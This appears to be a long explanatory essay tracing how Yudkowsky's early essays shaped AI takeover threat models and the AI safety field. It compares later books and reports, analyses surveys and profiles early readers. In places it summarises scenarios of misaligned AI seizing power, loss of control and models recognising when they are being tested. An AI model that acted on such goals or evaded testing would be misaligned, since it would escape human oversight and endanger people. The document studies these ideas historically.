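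The scenario depends heavily on AI speeding up AI research. If the speed-up were much weaker, the misaligned goals could still develop, but governments and companies would have years instead of months to respond. Kokotajlo and his co-authors based their dates on trends in AI performance and estimates of how much faster research would go, not on the origin of human intelligence.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025, stays closer to the essays. They argue that developers grow modern AI instead of designing it, and can't control what goals it ends up with. They compare training to evolution, which rewarded people for eating energy-rich food, though people went on to invent sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce similarly strange goals in AI, and they expect that humans would not survive a superintelligence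 achieving them.

*More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of the book, traces the book's basic story to mailing lists, white papers and especially the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, mostly between 2005 and 2008. In the older story, as the reviewer retells it, any values that programmers give an AI are distorted beyond recognition during foom, its rapid self-improvement. In the book, ordinary training already gives the AI the wrong values, so this part of the argument no longer needs self-improvement and is now closer to the argument that Ngo and colleagues make.

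The claim that people get only one chance is now central, and the book's conclusion would fail without either it or independence. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that developers can test an AI safely only while it is too weak to defeat them, but what matters is how it behaves once it is strong enough. Even if progress is gradual, there will be a first time that an AI is strong enough. Critics can answer that if each system is only slightly stronger than the last, what people learned from earlier systems should mostly still apply. The book's argument therefore needs some important difference between weak and strong AI, though that difference doesn't have to appear within days.

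### Official reports and company rules

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 has a much wider scope. More than 100 experts contributed, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It divides the risks into misuse, malfunctions and harm to society as a whole. One kind of malfunction is loss of control, in which AI operates outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. According to the report, the systems of the time couldn't yet cause this but were getting better at relevant skills, and models increasingly recognized when someone was testing them. Experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was.

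Most of their evidence comes from recent experiments. They treat an AI with harmful goals as one possibility among many, and don't assume that value is fragile, that takeoff will be sudden or that one system will win. If all five claims were false, they would have to shorten the part about loss of control but could keep most of the report.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) sets rules for deciding which AI capabilities need stronger safeguards. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. An AI reaches the highest level of self-improvement, "Critical", if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it can produce a new generation of models in about four weeks, a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI committed to halting further development at that point until it had worked out what safeguards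 were necessary.

OpenAI tries to measure recursive self-improvement. Its rules don't assume anything about what a self-improving AI would want, since people could misuse such an AI or lose control of it in several ways. The rules also work only if the AI's abilities grow slowly enough for tests to detect the growth in time. They would be useless in the most extreme scenario of 2008, in which an AI passes the threshold and takes over the same weekend. OpenAI's approach therefore keeps Yudkowsky's interest in self-improving AI but depends on the improvement being slower than he expected.

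### The documents compared

In the table, "milder" means that the argument includes a weaker form of the claim, and "optional" means that the argument would still work without the claim.

| Document | Independence | Fragility | Fast, local takeoff | One chance | Single control | Would its case survive if all five were false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser and Salamon | Uses | Uses | Uses | Uses | Optional | No |
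| *Superintelligence* | Uses | Uses | Uses, as likely | Uses | Uses, as likely | Only in part |
| *Concrete Problems* | Not needed | Milder | Drops | Drops | Drops | Yes |
| Carlsmith | Uses | Mainly in the last premise | Optional | Milder | Replaces with one or many AIs | No, but it needs little beyond independence |
| Kenton and colleagues | Uses | Drops | Optional | Milder | Optional | No, but it needs little beyond independence |
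| Ngo and colleagues | Uses | Milder | Optional | Milder | Optional | No, but it needs little beyond independence |
| *AI 2027* | Uses | Milder | Uses, over months | In one ending | Replaces with a deal between AIs | No |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Uses | Uses | Optional | Uses | Optional | No |
| International AI Safety Report | One possibility | Drops | Drops | Drops | Drops | Mostly |
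| Preparedness Framework | Not needed | Drops | Replaces with a measured speed-up | Drops | Drops | Yes |

The essays' claim that an AI's intelligence and goals are independent has lasted best. Most later writers who expect AI to take power still use it, but hardly any of their arguments depend on a fast takeoff or a single winner. These writers have added explanations of how training could go wrong, which the original argument lacked.

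Some important threat models draw little on the essays. When a terrorist uses AI to design a virus, the danger comes from the terrorist's goals, and the AI may be doing exactly what its user asks. In January 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described another path in "Gradual Disempowerment". Companies, governments and cultures currently serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can fill these roles, institutions may slowly stop responding to people, even if no AI rebels or deceives anyone. The researchers know the alignment literature well, but their argument draws more on economics and politics. It doesn't depend on strange goals or a fast takeoff, though they think people could find their loss of influence impossible to reverse.

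### How strong is the line of descent?

The best evidence for strong descent is Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Its main argument combines all five claims much as the essays do, and includes some of Yudkowsky's examples and terms. Later researchers treated the book as the standard account, whether they were building on it or, like Amodei and colleagues, trying to move away from it. Ben Goertzel (2015), in an essay also called *Superintelligence*, reviewed the book alongside Yudkowsky's collected essays and argued that Yudkowsky's ideas are easy to find in Bostrom's. Goertzel, an AI researcher, had been SIAI's director of research, so he knew the ideas well, although he was a critic of both men. On this view, someone who cites only Bostrom may still be using an argument that Yudkowsky put together.

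The case for weak descent begins with a message Bostrom sent to the Extropians mailing list on 6 December 1998. Yudkowsky had been arguing that it would be good to let a superintelligent AI choose its own morality. Bostrom replied that an AI could be highly intelligent without having any motive to act morally. He was therefore correcting Yudkowsky on independence almost eight years before the blog opened, and can hardly have learned the idea from the essays. The case is weaker for fragility and local takeoff, which Yudkowsky developed at much greater length than Bostrom had by 2009.

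The citations are also only weak evidence that these threat models came from the essays, though they are good evidence of Yudkowsky's influence. Muehlhauser and Helm, Amodei and colleagues, and Carlsmith all cite his 2008 book chapter, which can't have come from the blog because it was circulating as a draft before Overcoming Bias existed. They may have read the blog too.

Whether the argument has survived depends on what you count as the argument. Some writers have suggested that the case for AI risk "drifted" as its defenders gave up fast takeoff and other assumptions. Carlsmith sees some drift but thinks the basic idea has stayed the same: advanced AI agents would be very powerful, and if their goals were wrong, they might have reason to take power from people. He is right that this idea connects the older writings to the newer ones, but Bostrom and Omohundro had published most of it by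 early 2008, before Yudkowsky wrote his essays on possible minds and takeoff. The essays therefore contributed least to the part of the argument that has changed least. The milder form of fragility is the clearest exception, since Ngo and colleagues cite Yudkowsky for it and still need it to explain why an AI with some good values might not be safe.

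## What surveys show about where people first met the ideas

Citations show what researchers had read by the time they wrote a paper, but not what first made them think AI might be dangerous. Surveys can fill that gap, but most of those that cover where people "first heard" of something are about effective altruism, not AI risk, and most respondents are not AI researchers.

### Open Philanthropy's survey of 2020

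The most useful survey is one Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020. It wanted to know which books, organizations and events had led promising people to work on the long-term future, so it could make better grants. Eli Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that people could take part only by invitation. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people whose careers looked especially valuable and who had come to their attention since mid-2017. It sent 242 invitations, offered $200 for a questionnaire that took about three hours, and got 217 responses.

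About 90% of the people invited responded, so the answers describe that group well. But the group consisted of people whom a funder's advisers knew and thought highly of, including AI researchers, people working on pandemics and people building up the effective altruism movement. In *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, Rose (2021) reports that 68% had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

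Respondents described in their own words how they first learned about "EA/EA-adjacent ideas". The definition covered work on global catastrophic risks and the parts of rationalist thinking that concern improving the world, so someone who started with Yudkowsky's essays could count them. Rose read all the answers and gave each one up to three labels, with about 15% getting more than one. Some labels required judgement. For example, if a friend mentioned a book in passing and the respondent read it, loved it and then spent months on LessWrong, Rose counted the book and not the friend.

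Personal contact was the most common route, at about 26%. Another person played at least some part in 36% of cases, but no individual had introduced more than two respondents. About 4% first met the ideas in a class at school or university. Smaller shares named Bostrom's work or Scott Alexander's blog. The 4% is only about nine people, and with sampling error alone the true figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%.

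LessWrong was a somewhat more common starting point in this survey than in the much larger Effective Altruism Survey of the same year. Thirteen people, or 6%, had come across two sets of ideas, such as rationality and effective altruism, separately and only later learned that they were connected. Rose thought the real figure was probably much higher, because the survey had no question about this.

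Respondents were typically 20 years old when they first met the ideas, and the median year was 2015, so at least half met them six or more years after *Value is Fragile*. This is partly because Open Philanthropy wanted recent arrivals when it chose respondents. It therefore mostly missed people who had been around since the blog's early days, who are the most likely to have read the essays as they came out.

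### A Harry Potter novel and a popular blog

Some respondents had started with *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel in which Harry investigates magic by experiment. Yudkowsky published it online in instalments between 2010 and 2015 under the pen name "Less Wrong", so curious readers could easily find the site. Like LessWrong, the novel was a somewhat more common starting point among respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey than in the wider movement.

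The novel covers many of the same lessons about reasoning as the essays, but it isn't about AI, so someone who read only the novel would have learned little about optimization power or fast takeoff. Finding Yudkowsky through the novel also isn't evidence of having read the essays when they were new, because he began it a year after the last of the twelve main ones. The novel gave him a second way of reaching people, and some of its readers went on to the site where the essays were.

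Surveys probably undercount people who first met the ideas through the novel. In the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey, 111 people said that a particular book had introduced them to the movement, and only about five of them (4.5%) named the novel. But others chose the separate answer "LessWrong" and mentioned the novel when explaining their choice.

Tim Urban's blog Wait But Why reached people who may never have heard of Yudkowsky. Its long article on superintelligence drew on Bostrom and Kurzweil, and its article on careers sent readers to 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good through their work. Respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey cited both articles. The blog had introduced half as many of them as Giving What We Can had, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. Rose thought this was surprisingly good for a general-interest blog.

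Someone who learned about superintelligence from Wait But Why got Yudkowsky's ideas third-hand, if at all. Bostrom had used some of them in his book, and Urban retold the book for a popular audience. A survey would record this person under "Wait But Why", and they may never have read Yudkowsky's essays.

### First contact and lasting influence

People may first meet the ideas through one source and change their minds because of another. Open Philanthropy also measured influence, in four ways. In an open question, respondents named the four factors that had most increased the good they expected to do. They gave 867 answers, many of which had nothing to do with the movement, such as a supportive family. Rose also counted how many people mentioned each book, organization or person anywhere in this part of the survey.

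The other two measures used a fixed list of 34 organizations, written works and meeting places. Respondents named the three that had helped them most and also rated each one on how much it had helped or hindered them. "Helped" counted as 3 points and "slightly hindered" as -1. Someone who ticked both contributed the average, 1 point.

Rose found that Yudkowsky's works were among the few items that did well on every measure. The others were 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, FHI, local and university groups, and the works of Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer. LessWrong was in a "second tier" because it did as well as these on some measures but worse on others. Influence was spread quite widely, and no item earned more than 10% of the points.

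Bostrom's works were therefore among the strongest influences on people who had rarely first met the ideas through him. The same could be true of Yudkowsky, in which case counting only first contacts would understate his influence. A student might hear about AI risk from a friend, read *Superintelligence* and only then turn to Yudkowsky's essays, but still be persuaded mainly by them.

However, the list treated Yudkowsky's works as one item, so we can't divide his high score between the novel and the essays, or between the essays on AI and those on bias. The survey also provides little evidence about people he put off. Respondents gave more negative ratings to items connected with the rationalist community than to others, but anyone who disliked those ideas enough to leave would not have been invited.

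### The Effective Altruism Surveys

Since 2014, the Effective Altruism Survey has asked people where they first heard of the movement. Anyone can take it, and in 2020 it had about ten times as many respondents as Open Philanthropy's survey. LessWrong was the largest source in 2014, at 39.1%. By 2019 its share was 9.6%, level with 80,000 Hours and behind personal contacts at 14%, as Moss reports in *EA Survey 2019 Series*. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* also compares people by when they joined, and finds that LessWrong mattered less to newer members. Among respondents in 2024, LessWrong had introduced 7.7% of the men and 3.6% of the women to the movement.

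The 2014 figure is probably much too high. Organizers advertised the early surveys on LessWrong and in Facebook groups, and one of them admitted that the surveys had probably reached far more LessWrong readers than people who mainly went to local meetings. If people who came through LessWrong were twice as likely as others to take the 2014 survey, the true share would be about 24%. If they were four times as likely, it would be about 14%.

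How respondents were recruited still affects the results. In 2024, 8.4% of respondents said they had first heard of effective altruism from Alexander's blog, now called Astral Codex Ten. The figure falls to 4.6% without the people who found the survey through that blog.

LessWrong's share could also fall without fewer people coming from it. For example, if a movement grows from 1,000 members to 6,000, a drop from 39% to 6.5% still leaves 390 people. The decline shows that other routes grew much faster, especially 80,000 Hours, whose share rose from 3–5% in 2014 and 2015 to nearly 16% in 2024.

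LessWrong has declined less as an influence than as an introduction. In 2014, 44.1% of respondents said it had been important in getting them involved, but the figure has been around 20% since 2017. Many people now seem to find LessWrong after they are already involved. About a quarter of respondents in 2024 said Alexander's blog had been important. The blog may also spread some of LessWrong's ideas, since he was a prominent writer there before he started it.

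The larger problem is that the question is about effective altruism. The movement didn't adopt that name until late 2011, so nobody reading Overcoming Bias in 2008 could have heard of it there. Someone who learned about AI risk from the essays that year, and about effective altruism from a friend in 2013, would correctly answer "personal contact". Around 60% of the people in these surveys who prioritized the long-term future had previously put another cause first. Many of them must have joined because of global poverty or animal welfare and become interested in AI later, from a source the question doesn't cover.

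People also misremember. A few respondents said they had discovered the movement through 80,000 Hours in 2009 or 2010, before it existed.

In a survey from around 2018, 12% of all respondents had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, compared with 26% of those who favoured work on AI or the long-term future. People who came through LessWrong were about twice as likely as the average respondent to favour these causes. The site may have persuaded them, or it may have attracted people who already cared about AI. About three-quarters of the respondents who favoured these causes had first heard of effective altruism elsewhere.

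### LessWrong's censuses

LessWrong's users have surveyed themselves since the site's first months. LessWrong's *Surveys* lists results that Alexander posted in May 2009, a long series of later censuses, and one that opened in December 2025. Turnout has varied widely. The 2016 survey had more than 3,000 respondents, while the unofficial survey reported in *2020 LessWrong Demographics Survey Results* (Jacobs, 2020) had 61.

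A census of LessWrong's readers can show how they found the site and how much of the Sequences they have read. Because everyone who answers is already a reader, it can't show what share of AI safety researchers came from LessWrong. If 300 of 3,000 respondents worked on AI safety, they would make up 10% of respondents, but they could be most of the field or a small part of it, depending on how many researchers had never visited the site.

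Reading LessWrong in 2016 also differed from reading Yudkowsky's posts in 2008. By then other people had written thousands of posts, and his essays were several years back in the archive. Many of the site's writers had moved to their own blogs, which is why the 2016 census organizers called it a "diaspora" survey. A new reader might have started with the Sequences, as the site encouraged, or read only that week's front page.

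### Surveys of people in AI safety

In June and July 2022 Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI alignment research, asked people how useful they had found 24 resources on the subject, to see how his podcast compared with the others. He received 99 sets of ratings, and 30 of the respondents were doing paid technical research on alignment. Respondents rated only resources they had spent more than half an hour on, from 0 ("not at all" useful) to 4 ("extremely").

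Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had a total score of 166, one point below the highest, which went to the 80,000 Hours podcast. Its average rating was 2.6, so about 64 of the 99 people must have spent time on it. Among the paid researchers it came third, after conversations and talks with other researchers. This is good evidence that the book was still widely read in the field eight years after it came out.

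Filan's survey has no results for Yudkowsky's essays, because he didn't include them. His list had three sequences of posts from the Alignment Forum, all much more recent. He chose material that explains or summarizes research, so the omission doesn't show that people had stopped reading Yudkowsky. When professionals rated what they would recommend to newcomers, they gave their highest scores to an introductory course, "AGI Safety Fundamentals", and to Robert Miles's videos, which shows how introductions to the field had changed. Someone who started with these would probably meet several of the essays' ideas, with newer names and examples.

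Other surveys reached AI safety researchers but didn't ask where they first met the ideas. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports answers from people at OpenAI, FHI, MIRI, Berkeley and Open Philanthropy, which is close to the group we would want, but Bensinger asked them how large they thought the risk was.

At least one survey, and possibly two, asked how people had come to worry about AI. One, advertised on LessWrong, aimed to compare where people had first met the subject with what they now thought of it. A reader complained that the question had no good answer because they had picked up the idea gradually and couldn't say when they first knew about AI safety. The other, which may be the same survey described differently, asked 70 people about the arguments for AI risk and, in effect, what had convinced them. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys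 for field-building insights*, one of the people behind it offered to share the results privately. Seventy volunteers from a few online groups would be too few to settle how people generally came to worry about AI.

Who hears about a survey affects its results as much in AI safety as in effective altruism. AI Safety Support surveyed people interested in the field in early 2021, and one of its staff later estimated that half of the respondents came from Miles's YouTube audience. If the survey had asked where people first met the ideas, YouTube would have looked extremely important.

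Many AI researchers had not met the ideas at all. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that only 39% of the nearly 100 AI researchers Vael Gates interviewed had heard of AI alignment. Field's 2025 survey also found that many researchers didn't know AI safety terms, but he did not measure where people had learned them.

People arriving now may have first heard about AI risk in the news rather than on LessWrong. A December 2025 post in LessWrong's list of surveys puts the share of the American public aware that AI might threaten human survival at 24%. If that is roughly right, over 50 million adults are aware of the risk, and only a tiny fraction of them can have heard of it first on LessWrong. 80,000 Hours, now one of the largest routes into effective altruism, has also decided to concentrate on advanced AI, so more newcomers will probably learn about AI risk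 as soon as they encounter the movement.

### Rough shares by year of entry

These surveys allow a rough estimate of what share of people interested in AI came through LessWrong. The table starts with the share for everyone in effective altruism, using the corrected range for 2014 and the figures for women and men in 2024. It then assumes that the share among people who favoured work on AI or the long-term future was always 2.2 times as high, as it was around 2018.

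| Survey | Everyone | People favouring AI or the long-term future |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 14–24% | 30–53% (estimate) |
| Around 2018 | 12% | 26% (measured) |
| 2024 | 4–8% | 8–17% (estimate) |

The estimate for 2024 is probably too high. AI has become a much more common concern across the movement, so people from LessWrong no longer stand out as much. Each survey also includes people who joined years earlier, so the share among new arrivals was probably lower than the table suggests in every row. A reasonable estimate is that LessWrong introduced between a third and a half of the people who became interested in AI before about 2014. For those arriving in the last few years, the share is more likely to be below one in ten.

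The table leaves out the people to whom the essays probably mattered most. Those who took up AI safety between 2006 and 2010 did so before the Effective Altruism Survey existed, and Open Philanthropy's survey included few of them. They were a small group, but some went on to teach, hire or fund people who entered the field after them.

These figures also don't separate the essays from the rest of LessWrong. Some people in the table will have read *Value is Fragile* in their first week, and others will never have opened it. To measure the essays' own share, someone would have to ask a sample of people who have published AI safety papers when and where they first met a particular claim, such as that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and then ask separately which of the essays they had read and when.

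## Early readers who became researchers, founders and funders

Surveys don't name their respondents, so they can't show whether the essays reached the few people who later founded laboratories or decided which researchers got money. The comments under the original posts can help, because they carry dates and often real names. They prove that somebody read a post, but rarely that it changed their mind. Some readers have also explained, in interviews or posts of their own, what persuaded them and what they did next, though they may misremember or slant the story.

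### In the comments, 2008–2009

Shane Legg wrote four of the 45 comments under Yudkowsky's *Optimization*. He had just finished his doctoral thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", which won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. When he objected that a target's size doesn't show how hard it is to hit, a reader called Andy suggested converting hard problems into the terms of easy ones to compare their targets fairly. Legg answered that you can always do this by ranking every outcome from best to worst and picking the first. But whoever makes the list has already solved the problem, so picking the first item tests nothing.

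He also told Yudkowsky that only a strong believer in the "no free lunch" theorem could defend measuring an optimizer this way. According to the theorem, no search method beats any other when you average over all possible problems. On that average, any method takes about a thousand tries to hit a target that fills a thousandth of a very large space, so only the target's size matters. But real problems have patterns that a good method can exploit.

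Legg added that most of Yudkowsky's reply wasn't new to him, because he had met the same questions in his own work on defining machine intelligence. According to TIME, Legg had come up with the phrase "artificial general intelligence" independently in 2002 and popularized it with his former boss, Ben Goertzel. The thread shows that he was reading Yudkowsky closely in 2008, but not that the essays sparked his interest in the subject. In 2009, as a researcher at University College London, he met Demis Hassabis, and in 2010 they founded DeepMind with Hassabis's childhood friend Mustafa Suleyman.

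In 2011 Legg told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity within about a year of reaching human level, he said "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He shared Yudkowsky's worry but expected a different course of events, in which a team that understood a human-level AI would probably make it significantly superhuman before it began improving itself.

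Carl Shulman and Wei Dai both argued in the comments on *Value is Fragile* in early 2009. A reader, Patrick, had written that people are most motivated when they have somebody to fear and hate, and that most readers of the blog would like to lose this trait. Shulman asked whether he would also give up his special care for family, friends and lovers. Patrick thought he could lose the first trait and keep the second. Shulman replied that giving up large parts of our personality for practical benefits can be a real sacrifice. He was testing how much of human nature is worth preserving, a question the essay had left open.

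Dai disagreed with the idea that everything on the list should stay there. The taste for salt and sugar struck him as an accident of history, and he said he wouldn't hesitate much to replace it with something more interesting. He also argued with Tim Tyler about whether a utility function can describe any behaviour at all. Dai imagined a program that picks A when offered A or B, picks B when offered B or C, and picks C when offered C or A. If it were maximizing the utility of what it got, the numbers would have to satisfy

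u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)

which is impossible. Tyler said you could give the utility to "choosing A when the options are A and B" instead of to A itself. Dai answered that if you do this, almost anything counts as maximizing utility, and the theory loses its point. Their dispute matters for Friendly AI because a designer who wants to work out people's values from their choices may find choices like these.

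Dai and Shulman were both interested in the subject before the essay. Dai had written on SL4, Yudkowsky's older mailing list, and Shulman was already explaining the risks of AI to others in 2007. Shulman later worked for SIAI and FHI and advised Open Philanthropy. Dai continued to write for LessWrong, where his 2009 posts on decision theory started a line of research that MIRI took up.

Legg was one of about two dozen people who commented on *Optimization*, and his later career can make his comments seem more important than they were. Another commenter, Lara Foster, feared that an AI built to maximize human welfare would take away people's freedom, and she wanted to be free to mess up her own life. Yudkowsky replied that values like autonomy are one reason Friendly AI is difficult, since nobody wants an AI to choose the exact course of their life that gives them the most autonomy. People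 argued in these threads, and they didn't have to agree with Yudkowsky to take part.

### Jaan Tallinn

The clearest testimony about the essays comes from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and one of the founding engineers of Skype. When an interviewer at a 2018 conference asked which early arguments had persuaded him most, he said the main one was recursive self-improvement. In the transcript, *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat* (2018), he says he thinks I. J. Good first formulated the idea in 1965, but that he read it on Overcoming Bias when Yudkowsky was writing there. Yudkowsky put it so clearly that Tallinn accepted it. In this case, the essays passed on an older idea. Tallinn was looking back about ten years, but his account is easier to believe because he credited Good instead of giving Yudkowsky all the credit.

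He judged the argument as he would judge a program. Programmers, he said, learn what it means to specify a thought completely and how often something fails after they were sure it would work. He looked for bugs in the arguments of what he called "weird people at the Singularity Institute", and if he couldn't find any in an argument, he gave it some probability. He later did the same with newer arguments and came to hold a wider range of views than Yudkowsky's, though he said he missed the days when there was "just one fairly crisp idea of what might go wrong". By 2018 he also took seriously the possibility that deep learning would produce machines that could plan better than people but not understand their own workings. In that case, a sudden takeoff in a laboratory would not be an immediate danger, but the world would become unstable.

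Tallinn's money and reputation have had a large effect. By 2018 he had supported 10 to 20 organizations and projects, usually starting with a small sum and giving more to those that did well. He also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit. His co-founder at Cambridge, the philosopher Huw Price, had heard the arguments about such risks many times. According to Tallinn, Price wrote in the *New York Times* that he began to take them seriously only when someone with a reputation for practical work in software did.

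Tallinn also adapted the argument for new audiences. He told them that AI was an environmental risk, because a machine has no reason to preserve the conditions that keep people alive. He said a temperature change of a hundred degrees is tiny on an astronomical scale but would kill everybody within minutes. Someone who heard this from Tallinn might never learn that the essays had made the same point about a machine's indifference to people.

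### Holden Karnofsky's change of mind

Holden Karnofsky encountered Yudkowsky's ideas about AI at about the same time as Tallinn but took about eight years to act on them. In 2007 he co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities, and he later led Open Philanthropy. In his 2016 Open Philanthropy post *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalls that people such as Shulman and Michael Vassar introduced him to Yudkowsky's views in 2007. He enjoyed Overcoming Bias and liked that its posts spelled out the reasons for every belief. He also accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible and that nobody should assume it would be friendly.

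But he noticed that hardly any experts endorsed SIAI, and he assumed they had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish. SIAI's staff also seemed to think they might build a general AI themselves, well ahead of everyone else, which added to his doubts. In 2012 he wrote a long criticism of the institute on LessWrong. One of his main points was that future AI might work as a "tool" that shows people their options and lets them decide, rather than as an "agent" that acts to achieve a goal.

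In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco, where he met more people who worked in machine learning. He learned that their colleagues mostly had no interest in SIAI's questions or didn't want to look unserious by discussing them, but didn't necessarily have reasons for dismissing the risks. The biggest change came after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and found its message very similar to what MIRI had been saying for years, though clearer and more careful. He would have expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it.

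Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem, and Karnofsky didn't find the published criticisms compelling. None of the researchers used Karnofsky's own argument about tools. Friends in the field told him many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. By early 2015, after a conference on the subject, he had concluded that the strong counterarguments he had imagined didn't exist.

Tallinn checked the argument himself, while Karnofsky felt unqualified to judge it and looked for signs of what experts thought. His method was sensible for most subjects but failed here because, as he later decided, no established field had the relevant expertise. He knew the case for AI risk from the essays and their readers long before he believed it, but Bostrom's book and the reaction to it changed his mind. Karnofsky's account is unusually easy to check because it links to what he wrote in 2011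 and 2012. His change of mind led Open Philanthropy to become one of the main funders of AI safety research, and in 2017 it committed $30 million to OpenAI.

### Scott Alexander and Nate Soares

Scott Alexander discovered the community a few months before the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson, and was reading Overcoming Bias while it took place. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, written a few months after Yudkowsky's exchange with Christiano in late 2021, he compares the 2008 debate's importance to people interested in radical technology to that of the Lincoln–Douglas debates. He doesn't claim that it converted him, and he doesn't accept all of Yudkowsky's arguments. Christiano persuaded him not to give much weight to the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, and he complains that Yudkowsky keeps using it while warning against reasoning by analogy. Alexander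 has still passed on Yudkowsky's concerns through his blog and *AI 2027*.

Nate Soares arrived several years later. As a teenager, he wanted to redesign government so that people could test many reforms at once. In *On saving the world*, a 2014 LessWrong post, he says he had come to agree with MIRI's conclusions by July 2013. He wrote in the comments that he had really wanted to conclude that he should work on government reform. But he had no powerful friends or political influence, and most of the skills he had gained would also be useful for AI.

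Nate Soares used a MIRI workshop in December to test whether he could do the mathematics, and found that he could. Otherwise, he would have given money to AI safety and spent his time on reform. In June 2015, he announced in *I am Nate Soares, AMA* that he had just become MIRI's executive director, less than two years after he came to agree with the institute.

Soares wrote his account within months of these events, so it relies less on distant memories than Tallinn's does. But he was writing for LessWrong's readers, who would probably have enjoyed a story about someone who gave up his favourite cause because the arguments were against it. By the time he agreed with MIRI, the twelve main essays were more than four years old, and the institute had published many papers. He credits his career change to the case MIRI was making in 2013, which had grown out of the essays but went beyond them.

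### DeepMind and OpenAI

Yudkowsky now campaigns against building superintelligence, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter on 3 February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the post, which the AI newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reprinted, Altman said that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and was "critical in the decision to start openai".

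The newsletter's writer thought that Altman was retaliating because Yudkowsky had blamed him and his peers for humanity's likely extinction. Telling someone who fears AGI that he has brought it closer is an ambiguous compliment, so Altman had a reason to exaggerate. People have also exaggerated what Altman said. He wrote that Yudkowsky might at some point deserve the Nobel Peace Prize, but Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, calls Yudkowsky someone "who Sam Altman thinks deserves a Nobel Prize".

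Altman's claim about DeepMind has better independent support than his others. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also credits Yudkowsky with a part in introducing the company's founders to their first funder, Peter Thiel, who had helped Yudkowsky and Kurzweil start the Singularity Summit. Hassabis and Legg spoke at the summit in San Francisco in August 2010. The journalist Cade Metz later reported that Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel at Thiel's house that year.

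Thiel could invest in DeepMind without agreeing with the essays. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, he was comfortable with the company in 2010 partly because so few people would have backed it. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream for him. Yudkowsky introduced the founders to Thiel, which he could do because of SIAI and its conference. The founders had already met each other and might have found another investor, but early money for such an unfashionable project was valuable. Even with Thiel's support, DeepMind gradually ran short of money and sold itself to Google in 2014.

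The essays have a stronger connection to DeepMind through Tallinn, who had read them and accepted one of their main arguments. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn* lists him as a former investor in and director of DeepMind. Manifold's podcast episode *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk* describes his early investments in DeepMind and Anthropic as "foundational". These investments don't mean he thought companies were the best way to make AI safe. In 2018 he said that an organization trying both to do good and to make a profit would have to sacrifice some of each, and that he gave almost entirely to non-profits.

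Before he founded DeepMind, Legg knew the strategy of Yudkowsky's institute, SIAI, and rejected it. In a 2009 blog post quoted in *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, he wrote that SIAI seemed to consider AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, aiming at a provably correct design, could make it safe. He thought that "betting on one horse" like this would almost certainly fail. He proposed an organization that would back several promising teams, as a venture capital firm does, and drop those that made no progress. It would work on general safety ideas in the background and, once a team was getting close to AGI, concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

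Legg and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether people can make an AI safe late in its development. Legg thought in 2011 that theorists could usefully settle some questions early, but that any abstract analysis would be "very shaky" until somebody understood concretely how such a machine would work. Yudkowsky would reply that a team close to AGI may have little time left and may get only one chance. A LessWrong reader compared Legg's plan to the justification for gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. DeepMind became one of the competing teams rather than the fund Legg had described, but Legg knew the case against building AGI when he set out to build it.

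Altman's claim about OpenAI is harder to check. Its founders launched it in December 2015, partly because they didn't want Google, DeepMind's new owner, to control the technology. If Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get started, he may have helped give them that reason. Altman could also have met the argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he recommended on his blog in February 2015 as the best thing he had seen on the subject. In his 2023 post, he credits Yudkowsky but names no essay, so the post is weak evidence that the essays led to OpenAI.

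Yudkowsky's institute, SIAI, also supported AGI research directly. In *Dr. Ben Goertzel vs. Liron Shapira*, Shapira says that SIAI partly sponsored Goertzel's early work and that Goertzel strongly disagrees with Yudkowsky. SIAI did not persuade Goertzel that AGI was a threat. He expects it to be good for people as long as its development is open and no small group of companies or governments controls it.

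### David Krueger's other route

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, came to worry about human extinction in a different way. As a student at Reed College in 2007, he met an admirer of Ray Kurzweil who convinced him that creating AI would be the most important event in history. He expected it to take about a century. In late 2012 he watched an online course on neural networks by Geoffrey Hinton, whose team had just won a major image-recognition contest. He saw how well the methods worked, cut his estimate to a couple of decades and decided to join the field.

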